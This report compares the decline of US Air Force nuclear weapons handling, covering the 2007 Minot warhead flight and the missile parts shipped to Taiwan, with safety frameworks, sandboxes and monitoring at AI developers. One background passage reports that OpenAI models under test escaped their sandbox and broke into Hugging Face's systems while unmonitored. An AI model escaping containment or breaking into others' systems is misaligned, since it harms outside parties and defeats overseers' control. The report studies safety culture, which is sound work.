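# Organizational drift in AI developers' safety culture: evidence from the decline of US nuclear weapons handling

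## Background: nuclear weapons handling, AI safety procedures and organizational drift

Organizational drift occurs when an organization's practices gradually depart from its safety rules through small steps that each seem reasonable. The US Air Force is an unusually well documented case. In August 2007 one of its bombers carried six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana without anyone involved knowing they were aboard, and official inquiries traced the error to changes that had built up over more than a decade. Some researchers now see the same process in AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that these companies face the same organizational pressures that preceded the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*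 and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

The dispute is about safety culture, meaning the shared habits and priorities that determine how people follow safety rules when nobody is checking. Outsiders can rarely observe these habits directly, but they can read the written procedures and look for cases where people didn't follow them.

### How an air base controls a nuclear weapon

Nuclear surety is the US military's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under authorized control. The nuclear enterprise is the people, units, weapons and offices that maintain and operate US nuclear forces. *Nuclear Surety*, a Department of Defense handbook chapter, describes custody as the responsibility for controlling a weapon's transfer and movement and all access to it. The two-person rule requires at least two screened people who know the task to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and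 each must be able to recognize a wrong or unauthorized step. The screening includes a security investigation, a medical evaluation and an interview, and supervisors keep reassessing people after they start the job.

The Department of Defense's safety policy also forbids any deviation from established procedures except in an emergency. Unlike staff in most workplaces, nuclear crews have almost no room to adapt a procedure to the day's work, so an investigator can treat nearly any shortcut as a departure from the rule.

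The procedure that matters most here is the one for moving cruise missiles from storage to an aircraft. The missiles hang in sets of six on a frame called a pylon, and a B-52 bomber carries one pylon under each wing. From the outside, a missile with a live warhead looks the same as one with a training, test or inert payload, and in 2007 the rules allowed crews to store them all in one building. Staff had to mark the harmless pylons visibly. Beyond that, safety depended on people checking what was in each missile. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, sets out the steps:

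1. A breakout crew opens the storage building and verifies the status of every weapon in it, which should take about 45 minutes, before any other work begins there.
2. A convoy crew verifies the payload again and hitches the trailer to a tow vehicle.
3. At the aircraft, the crew chief verifies the payload before accepting the load. A load crew then mounts the pylon and checks the status of each missile.
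4. The aircrew checks every missile on both pylons before accepting them.

Four groups should therefore identify the payload in turn. If each missed a wrong payload one time in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, all four would miss it one time in 10,000. The protection is much weaker if each group assumes the previous one checked.

Inspectors then check the crews. In a technical inspection, described in the Department of Defense's *DOD NWTI System* (1996), they examine how a unit maintains, stores, moves and handles weapons, and commanders use the results to certify the unit for nuclear work. An operational readiness inspection tests whether the unit can prepare its aircraft for a nuclear mission. A no-notice inspection comes without warning, so it should give a better picture of ordinary habits than an inspection the unit has had time to rehearse for.

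Until June 1992, the bases with long-range bombers and missiles reported to Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force command devoted to nuclear forces, under a four-star general. The Air Force then dissolved SAC and spread its missiles, bombers, reconnaissance aircraft and refueling tankers among other commands. The bombers went to Air Combat Command, which had mainly run fighters. A B-52 can carry nuclear or conventional weapons, and strategic bombers had flown conventional missions for decades, so the same crews and headquarters have to divide their time between rehearsing the nuclear mission and flying conventional ones.

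### What AI developers' safety procedures consist of

The equivalent rules at AI developers are only a few years old, and the companies still rewrite them often. The central document is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it then requires. Anthropic issued its first in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, Anthropic defined levels of capability in that version, attached required safeguards to each, and committed to pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. The company replaced it with a substantially different version in February 2026. The edition in force from July 8, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is already version 3.4. Its main parts are a safety roadmap, risk reports and external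 review of those reports. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on such frameworks for their own rules.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires that a model reaching a "High" capability threshold not be released until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28 (OpenAI 2026), covers the company's legal obligations in California and Europe. It deals with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

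Before release, OpenAI's staff run evaluations, which are sets of tasks that stand in for a dangerous ability, and compare the scores with thresholds set in advance. They may then commission outside tests or bring in experts to attack the model. OpenAI treats one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools or prompting may later reveal more. The final decision is a "holistic judgment". This differs from the air base, where a missile either contained a warhead or did not, and a crew that failed to look had broken a rule. A committee that interpreted ambiguous test results too leniently may still have followed its procedure exactly.

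During testing and training, developers try to confine a model to a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep it away from the internet and other systems. Under OpenAI's governance framework, models run in sandboxes that restrict outgoing connections by default.

The newest rules cover training itself. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this. On November 18, it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which outlines safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* that,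 under this outline, OpenAI trains models offline, automatically halts a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

Developers monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers or acts, for signs of misbehavior. They also run classifiers, smaller programs that look for warning patterns in the model's internal activity. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's newest classifiers sample every token (a word or piece of a word) and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. They add about 20% to computing costs, a large daily expense for a system that may seldom raise an alert.

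Under OpenAI's incident plan, staff are to rate an incident's severity, notify the right teams, contain it, find the root cause and decide whether the law requires a report to the authorities. The first sign may come from automated monitoring, a user, a journalist or an employee. Escalation means passing such a warning to someone with the authority to stop the work. For sign-off on safeguards, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, which company leaders accept or reject. A board committee oversees the process.

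### Telling drift from its neighbors

Normalization of deviance, a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, is the process by which breaking a safety norm comes to seem normal because no disaster follows. Organizational drift is somewhat broader, since the rules can change as well as the practice. For example, crews once had to check serial numbers and sign a formal document each time a bomber weapon changed hands. The Air Force later dropped this requirement for bomber weapons but kept it for land-based missile warheads. The reason given to the Defense Science Board was that missile warheads routinely leave the base, while bomber weapons moved only on base, for exercises. After the change, a crew that skipped the signature broke no rule, although the control was weaker than before.

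In deliberate rule-breaking, by contrast, a manager knows the rule, weighs the disadvantages of obeying it against the benefits of ignoring it, and ignores it. Barkett and colleagues contrast this "amoral calculator" with Vaughan's account of *Challenger*, in which competent engineers and managers believed that the launch was safe. The difference matters for remedies because the threat of punishment may restrain a calculating manager but will do little to restrain people who do not think they are taking a risk.

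A procedure may also never have worked, in which case there was no earlier standard to slip from. This is a serious possibility for AI developers. Barkett and colleagues point out that none of the leading companies is much more than a decade old, and that where no mature standard exists, whatever the industry does becomes the baseline. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. Unless OpenAI had once routinely monitored comparable test runs and then stopped, that safeguard was missing from the start rather than eroded.

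Four tests help to sort such cases, and they apply to an air base and an AI developer alike.

1. Practice departs from the written rule. At the B-52 bases, convoy crews had taken to hitching up the trailer while the 45-minute check was still under way. A developer that released a model before finishing its required tests would meet this test too.
2. Senior attention has moved elsewhere. The Defense Science Board tracked the level of focus, the rank of the most senior person whose main daily work is the mission in question. A related sign is the lack of a mission owner, a senior person or command with authority, resources and accountability for that one mission.
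3. Checks fail to notice. For the Air Force the checks are inspections. For AI developers they are evaluations, monitoring and outside assessors, including embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with some of the access its employees have.
4. Warnings reach nobody who can act. This covers a concern that stalls partway up and a report that lands with an office that has no power over the work. It does not cover a warning that the responsible leader hears and rejects, which is a decision and may be a bad one.

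An organization could meet all four tests without having drifted. A young company with poor testing and no clear lines of authority might meet them from its first day. Distinguishing drift from a weak start requires dated evidence of a change, so the first test counts most when someone can show that practice, or the rule itself, used to be stricter.

### What evidence exists

Evidence of that kind exists for the Air Force. The Defense Science Board's investigators read the directives and checklists, interviewed crews and compared the organization of 2007 with that of 1990. The same task force later published its *Final Report on Nuclear Weapons Inspections* (2008) and, some years after that, a follow-on review. The Secretary of Defense appointed a separate Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management in June 2008, and the U.S. Senate (2008) questioned the investigators at a hearing. Inspection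 grades are also available over a long period. The Washington Times (2009) reported that the Air Force failed five of 22 surety inspections in 2008, the fourth time since 1992 that it had failed at least five. No AI developer could have such a series yet, because the first safety frameworks date from 2023.

The nuclear record has its own weaknesses. The most detailed account of the 2007 flight is classified, and investigators tend to find a decline leading up to any embarrassing incident. But hindsight cannot explain all the evidence of decline, because advisory panels had reported fading attention and expertise in 1995 and 1998, long before the flight.

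Most of what outsiders know about AI developers comes from the companies themselves, through frameworks with dated revisions and reports on their own incidents. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI (2026) had the security company CrowdStrike help check its findings, and worked with two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, on an outside assessment of the models' behavior. The company and two independent firms published technical reports on August 26, but Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed some matters. Press accounts and staff testimony fill some gaps, but companies contest them. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI replied that the team remains, as Constantin (2026) records in *OpenAI preparedness team*. The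 Defense Science Board could settle a similar question about the Air Force by asking who held which post.

The nuclear record is fuller partly because the government owned the weapons, employed the crews and appointed the investigators, and partly because the failure had already happened. Barkett and colleagues concede that full evidence of normalization of deviance exists only after a disaster, and that what is visible at AI developers today is consistent both with drift and with companies learning under difficult conditions. A thin record of erosion at these companies is therefore only weak evidence that none is taking place.

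They propose a partial test for telling learning from drift. Policy revisions should follow new safety information if a developer is learning, and competitors' moves if it is drifting. Anyone can try this test on the published version histories. But it works only for written rules, and outsiders mostly learn about practice when an incident exposes it or an employee talks.

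## Accident investigations: the warheads flown from Minot and the parts sent to Taiwan

In 2007 the Air Force was retiring its nuclear-armed Advanced Cruise Missiles. Crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota replaced the warheads with dummy payloads, and B-52s then carried the missiles, 12 at a time, to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. By late August these flights had become routine.

### From the storage building to Louisiana

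A B-52 from Barksdale was due to collect two pylons on August 30. According to the Defense Science Board, the trouble began when Minot's munitions staff decided to swap one of them for another whose missiles had parts nearer their expiry dates. They wrote the change into the movement plan, but the crews' daily work documents still listed the original pair. Nobody had removed the warheads from the pylon that was no longer meant to go.

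*The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (Spencer, Ludin and Nelson, 2012), a study for the Air Force's Air University that drew on more than 100 interviews, describes how such a change could get lost. The squadron had a published maintenance schedule but did not use it, partly for simplicity and partly to avoid possible problems with classified information. Instead, it relied on one inexperienced airman to pass on complicated details in a PowerPoint slide. At the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing published as *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), three Air Force generals likewise blamed an informal scheduling process that had undercut the official one.

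The four payload checks exist to catch mistakes of this kind. The check is easy to do, since it only requires looking through a small window in each missile and reading the markings inside. The breakout crew entered the storage building with a work document that named the wrong pylon, and did not check that pylon's missiles properly. The convoy crew also towed the pylon away without checking them. A deputy maintenance chief noticed that the pylon's number was not the expected one, but neither told a supervisor nor asked anyone to look at the payload. The munitions office allowed the move without confirming the pylon's status. The crew chief signed for the load at the aircraft. The bomber's radar navigator then inspected only one missile, which was on the harmless pylon, and assumed the other 11 were harmless too.

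Major General Douglas Raaberg, who led the Air Force's investigation, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that about 10 people had been involved in breaking five procedures and that another 10 to 15 had contributed to three scheduling errors.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* (2008) dates the loading to August 29, so the bomber stood at Minot overnight with six live warheads under one wing. The Air Force normally posts extra guards when a plane on the flight line carries nuclear weapons, but it posted none at Minot. On August 30 the bomber flew about 1,400 miles to Barksdale, and its pilots did not know the warheads were aboard. It stood there for nine hours before a convoy crew came to take the missiles into storage. This crew looked through the windows, as the procedure required, and found the warheads. More than 36 hours had passed without anyone noticing they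 were gone.

The Barksdale crew discovered the warheads without an alarm or inventory count to prompt them. If they had trusted the paperwork as the others had, the warheads would have gone into storage as dummies, and it is hard to say for how long. Lieutenant General Daniel Darnell assured the senators that the weapons were never armed and never left the hands of American airmen. Both statements are true, but luck had a lot to do with the second, because people guard warheads less closely when they think the warheads are dummies.

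### How the checks had changed before 2007

The Defense Science Board did not think the crews' belief that the missiles were harmless was a sufficient explanation. The same checklist applied whatever payload a crew expected to find. When investigators later talked to other breakout, convoy, load and flight crews, they found significant confusion about what the procedure required. The checklists included the instruction to "verify which payload is installed", but some crews did not take this to mean a physical check. Someone who had found the paperwork in order could therefore believe that the check was done.

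The later accounts disagree about what the rules were. The Board counted the crew chief's inspection as one of the required checks. According to Spencer and colleagues, no technical order required Minot's crew chief to inspect the missiles, because the mission was supposed to be nonnuclear. They also say the crew chief had no training in nuclear weapons. At Barksdale, the person who signed for a load was a team chief with nuclear knowledge, and nobody could explain why the two bases differed. If Spencer and colleagues are right, one of the four checks was missing from the start at Minot, at least on ferry flights.

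The clearest breach of a written rule was hitching up the trailer during the breakout crew's 45-minute check. Crews had adopted this habit to save time and followed it again in August 2007. It probably reduced safety more than the few minutes saved would suggest, because a crew that found a live warhead after the trailer was hitched would have to stop colleagues who were about to leave, rather than just report it.

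The marking of harmless pylons weakened without anyone clearly breaking a rule. Crews had once put placards on several sides of such a pylon and orange cones around it. By 2007, Minot used one 8-by-10-inch sheet of paper, placed somewhere on the pylon. The Defense Science Board could find no directive describing what the marking should look like. The change mattered because the signs went on harmless pylons, and a live one stood out only by having none. Most people would stop if they saw a pylon without cones next to one with cones, but they could assume that a missing sheet of paper had fallen off or was on the far side.

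In other cases the rule no longer existed. The Air Force had dropped signed custody transfers for bomber weapons. These might not have caught the error at Minot, because serial numbers that matched the outdated work document would have looked correct. But they would have forced four groups to stop and examine the load, and a record of the warheads' own serial numbers should have revealed the warheads.

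Spencer and colleagues found two more changes of this sort. The Air Force prohibited storing nuclear and nonnuclear weapons together until at least 1992, and they found no record of when that policy changed. A check of each missile's status had also disappeared from the loading checklist at some point in the previous ten years, and it was unclear whether anyone had told headquarters.

The Board concluded that the shortcuts had developed without adequate review or approval above the wing, the unit that runs a base's bombers. At Minot this was the 5th Bomb Wing, about 3,600 people under a colonel. Units were supposed to send local changes to their command's headquarters for review, but Spencer and colleagues report that few did and that nobody enforced the requirement. So if anyone judged a shortcut, it was often the people whose time it saved. They could also see only their own part of the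 process. For example, a convoy crew that relied on the breakout crew's check had no reason to know that the breakout crew was now rushing it.

In the spring of 2007, before the flight from Minot, the wing identified the risk that someone could mistake a nuclear warhead for a nonnuclear one, according to Spencer and colleagues. Staff at a meeting dismissed it because they thought there were too many safeguards for that to happen. This account comes from anonymous interviews held some years later, and people tend to remember warnings after an accident. If it is accurate, staff worried less about the earlier checks because they trusted the later ones.

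These changes are organizational drift in the sense used here, because practice and some of the rules had once been stricter. The evidence on timing is weaker, because the Board compares conditions before and after but mostly says only that the changes happened "over time". The safeguards could have weakened slowly over 15 years, or in a few abrupt steps that nobody wrote down.

### Missile parts shipped as helicopter batteries

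In March 2008, while the Air Force was still dealing with the Minot affair, American officials discovered that they had sent Taiwan four forward section assemblies for the Minuteman III, a land-based intercontinental nuclear missile. Each assembly holds fuse equipment and forms the front of a reentry vehicle, the cone that carries a warhead down to its target. The assemblies were classified but contained no nuclear material, as Air Force Secretary Michael Wynne stressed at a press conference, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

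Defense Secretary Robert Gates gave the investigation to an outsider, Admiral Kirkland Donald, who ran the Navy's nuclear reactor program. In *Investigation into the Shipment of Sensitive Missile Components to Taiwan* (2008), Donald found a series of ordinary warehouse errors that nobody was in a position to catch. The public version of his report omits many of the early steps, which Spencer and colleagues describe.

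In early 2005, a computer program that balances stock between bases calculated that F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming needed ten more of the assemblies. A depot at Hill Air Force Base in Utah sent them. Four days after they arrived, an item manager three months into the job decided that Warren had too many and told its staff to return four. The staff packed the shipping papers inside the containers but did not mark the stock number on the outside.

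Warehouse staff at Hill should have opened the containers, compared the contents with the papers and returned a receipt. They left the containers closed, and Warren never followed up on the missing receipt. The parts went into the unclassified warehouse. When someone later scanned a barcode and got no result, the staff picked a stock number that fitted the hazard label, the one for a helicopter battery.

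Taiwan had ordered helicopter batteries. Hill shipped the four containers on August 1, 2006, and they arrived in October and November. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies all the armed services and ran the warehouse, received a report of the discrepancy in January 2007. It authorized disposal of the items without establishing what they were, and did not resolve the report until March 2008. The parts had been under Taiwanese military control for about 17 months when American officials recovered them on March 21.

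As at Minot, people relied on a label when they could have looked at the object, but the background was different. Until the late 1990s, a Nuclear Weapons Directorate in San Antonio managed 11,796 nuclear-related items for the Air Force, including these assemblies. It had its own specialists, a warehouse with a separate area for classified equipment, and a database that tracked individual components by serial number. In 1995 a commission on base closures recommended closing the directorate's logistics center, and the Air Force distributed its work. In July 1999 a memorandum abolished the special category for these items and transferred them to three general logistics centers. From then on the missile parts went through the same supply system as ordinary spares. The Air Force also canceled the detailed local instructions for shipping and receiving nuclear components, and the three centers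 did not replace them.

According to Donald, the ordinary supply system could have kept the parts under control if everyone had used it flawlessly. But mistakes happen in any large supply system, and an error rate that is tolerable for less sensitive goods is too high for parts of a nuclear missile. The old directorate had provided a second layer of control. In his view, the commands that removed that layer made their decisions one at a time, without appreciating the consequences for the whole system.

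The Taiwan shipment is therefore a better example of drift through the rules themselves than of crews inventing shortcuts out of their superiors' sight. Headquarters staff made the decisive changes in writing, as part of base closures and a general reorganization of logistics, and each change had a plausible administrative reason. Warehouse staff also broke rules, most obviously by not opening the containers. Auditors had noted in 2005, before the shipment, that depot staff were failing to open and inspect containers as the rules required.

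### How common the lapses were, and what caused them

The investigators mostly agree on how the two accidents happened. They differ on small points, such as the date of the flight, which Spencer and colleagues put at August 31, and whether Minot's crew chief had to inspect the missiles. Accident investigation is good at reconstructing events like these because the investigators know the outcome and can trace it back through the people and documents involved.

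The investigation gives much weaker evidence of how often crews had skipped the same checks before. As far as anyone knows, every earlier ferry flight carried only dummy warheads, so a flight whose crew skipped the checks would have looked the same afterwards as one whose crew inspected all 12 missiles. The Air Force verified its entire stockpile of nuclear weapons after the incident, which makes another lost warhead very unlikely but cannot reveal skipped inspections. The Board's interviews suggest that misunderstandings were common among B-52 crews, though it published no count. At least one crew, the convoy crew at Barksdale, was still checking.

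Some figures exist for the supply system, mostly from auditors who were not investigating an accident. In 2005 the Air Force Audit Agency found that bases failed to file a discrepancy report in 61% of the cases that called for one. The contractor at the Hill warehouse advertised an error rate of one in 180,000 transactions for classified shipments, which Donald considered suspect because it counted only reported errors. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspectors Had Concerns* describes an audit, some months after the shipment to Taiwan, that found staff had not properly accounted for 20 of 21 sampled lines of missile components.

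Donald's team also learned of a fifth forward section assembly in unclassified storage, under the stock number of a different battery. It had reached Hill about a year after the other four. The figures make it likely that the Taiwan shipment was an unlucky result of common lapses, although a sample of 21 is small and a missing inventory entry is far less serious than a missing missile part. No comparable figures exist for the crews who handled bomber weapons.

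The cause is harder to establish than the frequency. Donald traced both incidents to "the gradual erosion of nuclear standards" and a lack of effective oversight by Air Force leaders. The Air Force's own investigation also cited a declining focus on the nuclear mission, but it blamed a breakdown of discipline among a small group of airmen too. In a statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Senator John Warner objected that the explanations of an isolated incident and a long-term decline seemed to contradict each other.

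The explanations can be reconciled, since a long decline may leave many units vulnerable while only one has the accident, but something local must then explain why it happened at Minot. Neglect by senior leaders cannot fully explain the accident, because a bomber crew flying for Barksdale skipped its check while a convoy crew at Barksdale, under the same distant leadership, did its check.

Missile units offer a rough comparison because they had no conventional mission to distract them. If competition from conventional work was the main cause of the decline, these units should have kept their standards. The Defense Science Board judged that the missile forces had remained tightly focused on their mission, and Raaberg wrote that he had not seen the same erosion in the missile wing at Minot.

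Three months after the Board's report, Donald described a decline in authority, technical competence and standards within the land-based missile force. His team found misleading labels and poor control of parts in the missile wings' own storage areas. The two assessments partly concern different work. The Board considered whether the wings stayed ready for their mission, while Donald traced parts through maintenance and supply. Even so, his findings count against the idea that conventional duties alone caused the decline. Neglect by senior leaders, poor training or badly designed procedures could still explain both cases.

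Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that a true root cause analysis is impossible, because nobody can go back, change a key decision and see what would have happened. Their list of causes rests on the judgment of experts who all knew the outcome. Neither inquiry measured how often crews skipped checks at bases where nothing went wrong, or whether they did so more often as senior attention fell. An investigator would need that information to test whether fading attention caused the lapses.

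## Organizational reviews: how attention left the nuclear mission and which signs showed it

The idea that fading attention caused the lapses at Minot comes mainly from three reviews published in 2008. The reviewers examined how the Air Force and the Pentagon had managed staff, money and command posts since the end of the Cold War, and argued that this history explained the lapses in the storage building.

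### Three panels and their verdicts

The Defense Science Board assigned the review to its permanent task force on nuclear weapons surety, an 11-member committee under Larry Welch, a retired general and former Air Force chief of staff. The task force finished gathering information in December 2007, after meeting officials in the Pentagon, maintenance and flight crews at both bomber bases, and, for comparison, people from the missile wings and a Navy weapons facility. Welch told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the task force had found causes at three levels: crews had not followed sound procedures, few senior officials still worked mainly on nuclear matters, and people throughout the nuclear enterprise believed that the country's leaders no longer valued their work.

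The US Air Force ran its own Blue Ribbon Review, led by Major General Polly Peyer. Her team of 30 visited 29 locations and interviewed 822 people. Its verdict was the mildest of the three, that nuclear surety was "sound, but needs strengthening". But it agreed that focus on the nuclear mission had declined since 1991 and that expertise was fading.

In June 2008, Gates appointed an outside panel, the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management, led by James Schlesinger, a defense secretary in the 1970s. Its *Phase I* report (2008) came out three months later. The panel's eight members visited six bases and listed 23 people they had interviewed, the most junior of whom were colonels. They called the decline in the Air Force's commitment to its nuclear mission "unambiguous, dramatic, and unacceptable" and found that no single command was in charge of the mission.

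These verdicts are closer than they sound, because all three panels thought that attention had fallen, and Welch also told the senators that the weapons were as secure as they had ever been. The panels disagreed about whether a safety program can be sound while the attention that supports it is declining. The Air Force was judging itself a few months after the Minot flight, so its description of the program as "sound" deserves some skepticism.

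### Good reasons, one at a time

The Defense Science Board listed eight changes behind the decline. The Soviet Union collapsed, and the nuclear forces shrank. The Pentagon spread responsibility for nuclear matters across more offices, and the Air Force dissolved SAC. Strategic Command, the joint headquarters that took over nuclear war planning in 1992, acquired many other missions. Headquarters kept losing staff, hardly any new nuclear weapons were in development, and a succession of conflicts needed people and aircraft. The Board thought there were good reasons for most of these changes and that some were clearly positive, but it objected to their cumulative effect on attention to the nuclear mission.

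Schlesinger's task force made the same argument, observing that many of the changes were independent of one another and seemed unremarkable at the time. Some corrected real weaknesses. After the 1991 Gulf War, SAC's commander said his organization had not been ready for a conventional war of that size, so it was sensible to train bomber crews for conventional missions.

The Eighth Air Force, the headquarters directly above the bomber wings, is the best example of how reasonable steps together drew attention away from the nuclear mission. According to the Defense Science Board, the Air Force already knew that a command dominated by fighters gave too little attention to unusual missions, and had moved its transport and special operations aircraft out of such commands for that reason. When it put the bombers under Air Combat Command in 1992, it assigned them to the Eighth, a bomber headquarters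 since early in the Second World War, hoping to preserve their focus.

The leaders of 1992 foresaw the danger and set up a safeguard against it. Their successors then gave the Eighth Air Force several nonnuclear missions, reduced its staff, and moved bomber training, operations and maintenance up to Air Combat Command to save headquarters posts. By 2007 the Eighth had no day-to-day responsibility for the B-52s. No headquarters above the wing concentrated on the bombers' nuclear mission, though probably no one ever decided on that arrangement.

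Strategic Command followed a similar path. Nuclear deterrence was its only mission until 2002, when it merged with the command for space operations and took on new missions, including missile defense, intelligence and computer networks. Schlesinger's task force found that the command's leaders had assumed the nuclear mission could sustain itself with less oversight while the staff set up the new ones. The nuclear mission had run well for decades, which probably made reducing oversight look like a small risk.

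The panels gave roughly this account of how a reorganization in Nebraska or the Pentagon could lead to a crew not looking through a missile's window. When senior people stop working on a mission, it loses money, posts and training time. Ambitious people avoid it, and experienced people retire. The remaining crews handle weapons less often and take the work less seriously. The Defense Science Board found some support for the last step in its interviews. Crews had come to see taking nuclear weapons out of storage, loading them and returning them as an exercise, and most had never served on nuclear alert, when bombers stood armed and ready to take off. The Board acknowledged that broad statements about attitudes are risky.

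The argument that many innocent-looking changes added up is plausible but loose. None of the panels estimated how much any one change contributed, and a critic could compile a similar list for a headquarters that never had an accident. The argument is easier to judge when broken down into things that somebody could have counted.

### Six signs, and whether anyone could have read them

The Defense Science Board's main measure, the level of focus, shows how far down the ranks daily responsibility for nuclear work moved between 1990 and 2007.

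| Organization | 1990 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | Senate-confirmed assistant, reporting directly to the secretary on safety and security | Deputy to an assistant with several missions |
| Pentagon policy office | Deputy assistant secretary | Mid-level civil servant |
| Joint Staff | Two-star general or admiral | Colonel or Navy captain |
| Air Staff | Two-star general | Colonel |
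| Navy Staff | One-star admiral | Mid-level civil servant |
| Joint command for nuclear forces | Four-star general | Colonel or Navy captain |
| Air Force major command | Four-star general | Colonel |
| Air Force bomber headquarters | Two three-star generals | One three-star general with several missions |

The table slightly exaggerates the fall because one man, SAC's commander, held both of the four-star posts counted for 1990. It also obscures the timing. The Air Force's major command lost its nuclear four-star general in June 1992, when SAC closed, but Strategic Command kept a four-star commander with a purely nuclear mission for another ten years. At least in these two rows, attention dropped in a few large steps with known dates, which fits poorly with the gradual decline the panels describe.

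The three reviews contain figures for five more signs. Most were on file before August 2007, though not always in a form that a busy commander would have noticed.

1. The level of focus fell from generals and senior officials to colonels and mid-level civil servants. Anyone with an organization chart could have seen this in a single headquarters. The Defense Science Board thought that hardly anyone had considered the effect of making the same cut in nearly all of them.
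2. In the Air Force component of Strategic Command, 13 of 31 authorized nuclear-related posts were empty. The personnel office must have known this. Commanders elsewhere could be misled, however, because Schlesinger's task force found that manning reports still counted a post as filled when its holder had deployed overseas.
3. B-52 crews and weapons handlers typically estimated that they spent between 5% and 20% of their time on the nuclear mission. The Defense Science Board's investigators learned this by asking them after the accident. A commander could have asked earlier, but the Board gives no comparable figure for any previous year, so the estimate shows a low level rather than a measured fall.
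4. In 1992, 10 of the 12 training flights that each bomber crew flew were for the nuclear mission. By 2007 the initial B-52 course included none, only one session in a simulator, and its instructors were not themselves qualified for nuclear missions. Course outlines would have shown the change as it happened. Schlesinger's task force took the 1992 figure from a study that an Air Force major had written in June 2006, 14 months before the accident.
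5. The Pentagon's budget for strategic forces fell by about 65% after inflation between 1990 and 2007. This was the most public sign and the hardest to interpret. Deployed strategic warheads were due to fall by about 75% by 2012, which makes the budget cut look modest. Schlesinger's task force instead compared it with the types of nuclear system the Air Force had to maintain, which had fallen by only 35%, and called the cut disproportionate. The budget category also included some nonnuclear forces.
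6. Between 2000 and 2007, promotion rates for bomber navigators with nuclear experience were 4 to 14 percent below the Air Force average for majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels. An internal Air Force report had recorded officers' complaints about this in 1998, and personnel staff could have calculated the rates every year. Schlesinger's task force gave navigators as an example and published no figures for other specialties, so the gap may have been smaller elsewhere.

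Among the less clear-cut signs, the Air Force had not held a large end-to-end nuclear exercise since 1995 or updated its nuclear deterrence doctrine since 1998. One munitions unit had gone from 94 nuclear weapons maintenance posts to 33, partly because a weapon had been retired, but the Air Force's own manpower experts later concluded that the cuts had gone too far.

Someone who had put all these signs together in 2006 would have known that the mission was losing priority and experienced people. They could not have learned from the signs or from inspection results that crews had stopped looking inside the missiles. They could reasonably have concluded that the Air Force was adjusting to the end of the Cold War. The signs were a stronger reason to examine the crews' work more closely than to predict an accident.

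A record of small errors would have been more direct evidence, but the Air Force kept a poor one. Air Combat Command gave Hans Kristensen a list of 237 minor nuclear weapons incidents and deficiencies since 2001, which he describes in *Nuclear Safety and the Saga About the Missing Bent Spear*. Until the command set up a database in 2005, the Air Force deleted such reports after fixing the problem, or after two years. The early part of the list is therefore probably incomplete, and nobody could have used it to tell whether errors were becoming more common. The list also didn't show the Minot flight in the more serious category where it seemed to belong.

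### The warnings of 1995, 1998 and 2006

Official panels had noticed several of these signs long before the accident. In 1995 the Joint Advisory Committee on Nuclear Weapons Surety, an earlier form of Welch's task force, reported that bomber units still showed pride and high competence in the nuclear mission. But it warned that they were relying on experience gained under SAC. It said that as new commanders and crews replaced people who had grown up with the mission, the newcomers' attitudes would inevitably reflect the weaker interest of senior leaders.

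This was a good forecast because it included a mechanism and implied a delay. The units would look fine for some years and then get worse through ordinary turnover.

By 1998 a separate Defense Science Board panel had found that attention to the nuclear mission at Air Force headquarters had fallen precipitously, and it said the decline in the value placed on nuclear expertise should be reversed at once. It still rated expertise in the operational units highly. According to Spencer and colleagues, an Air Force staff report from the same year noted many of the problems that investigators would cite a decade later. That report also found that airmen in the nuclear field kept to high standards.

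In December 2006, eight months before the warheads left Minot, a third panel described senior Department of Defense leaders' attention to the nuclear mission since the Cold War as "minimal at best".

The Defense Science Board noted that senior leaders seemed to receive these reports well but carried out very few of the recommendations with lasting effect. Welch described to the Senate Armed Services Committee a cycle in which his task force and others found deficiencies, officials corrected them, attention faded, and new deficiencies appeared. For example, by 1998 the Air Force's chief of staff had responded to the decline by creating a special directorate for nuclear issues, which also had to deal with the spread of other countries' weapons. The third panel could find no office at Air Force headquarters that had "nuclear" in its title by 2006, after several reorganizations.

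In this instance the warning reached someone who could act, and he did, but the remedy then lapsed. This kind of failure is easier to miss than a warning that never gets past a junior officer, because for a year or two everyone could point to the new office as evidence that the warning had been heeded.

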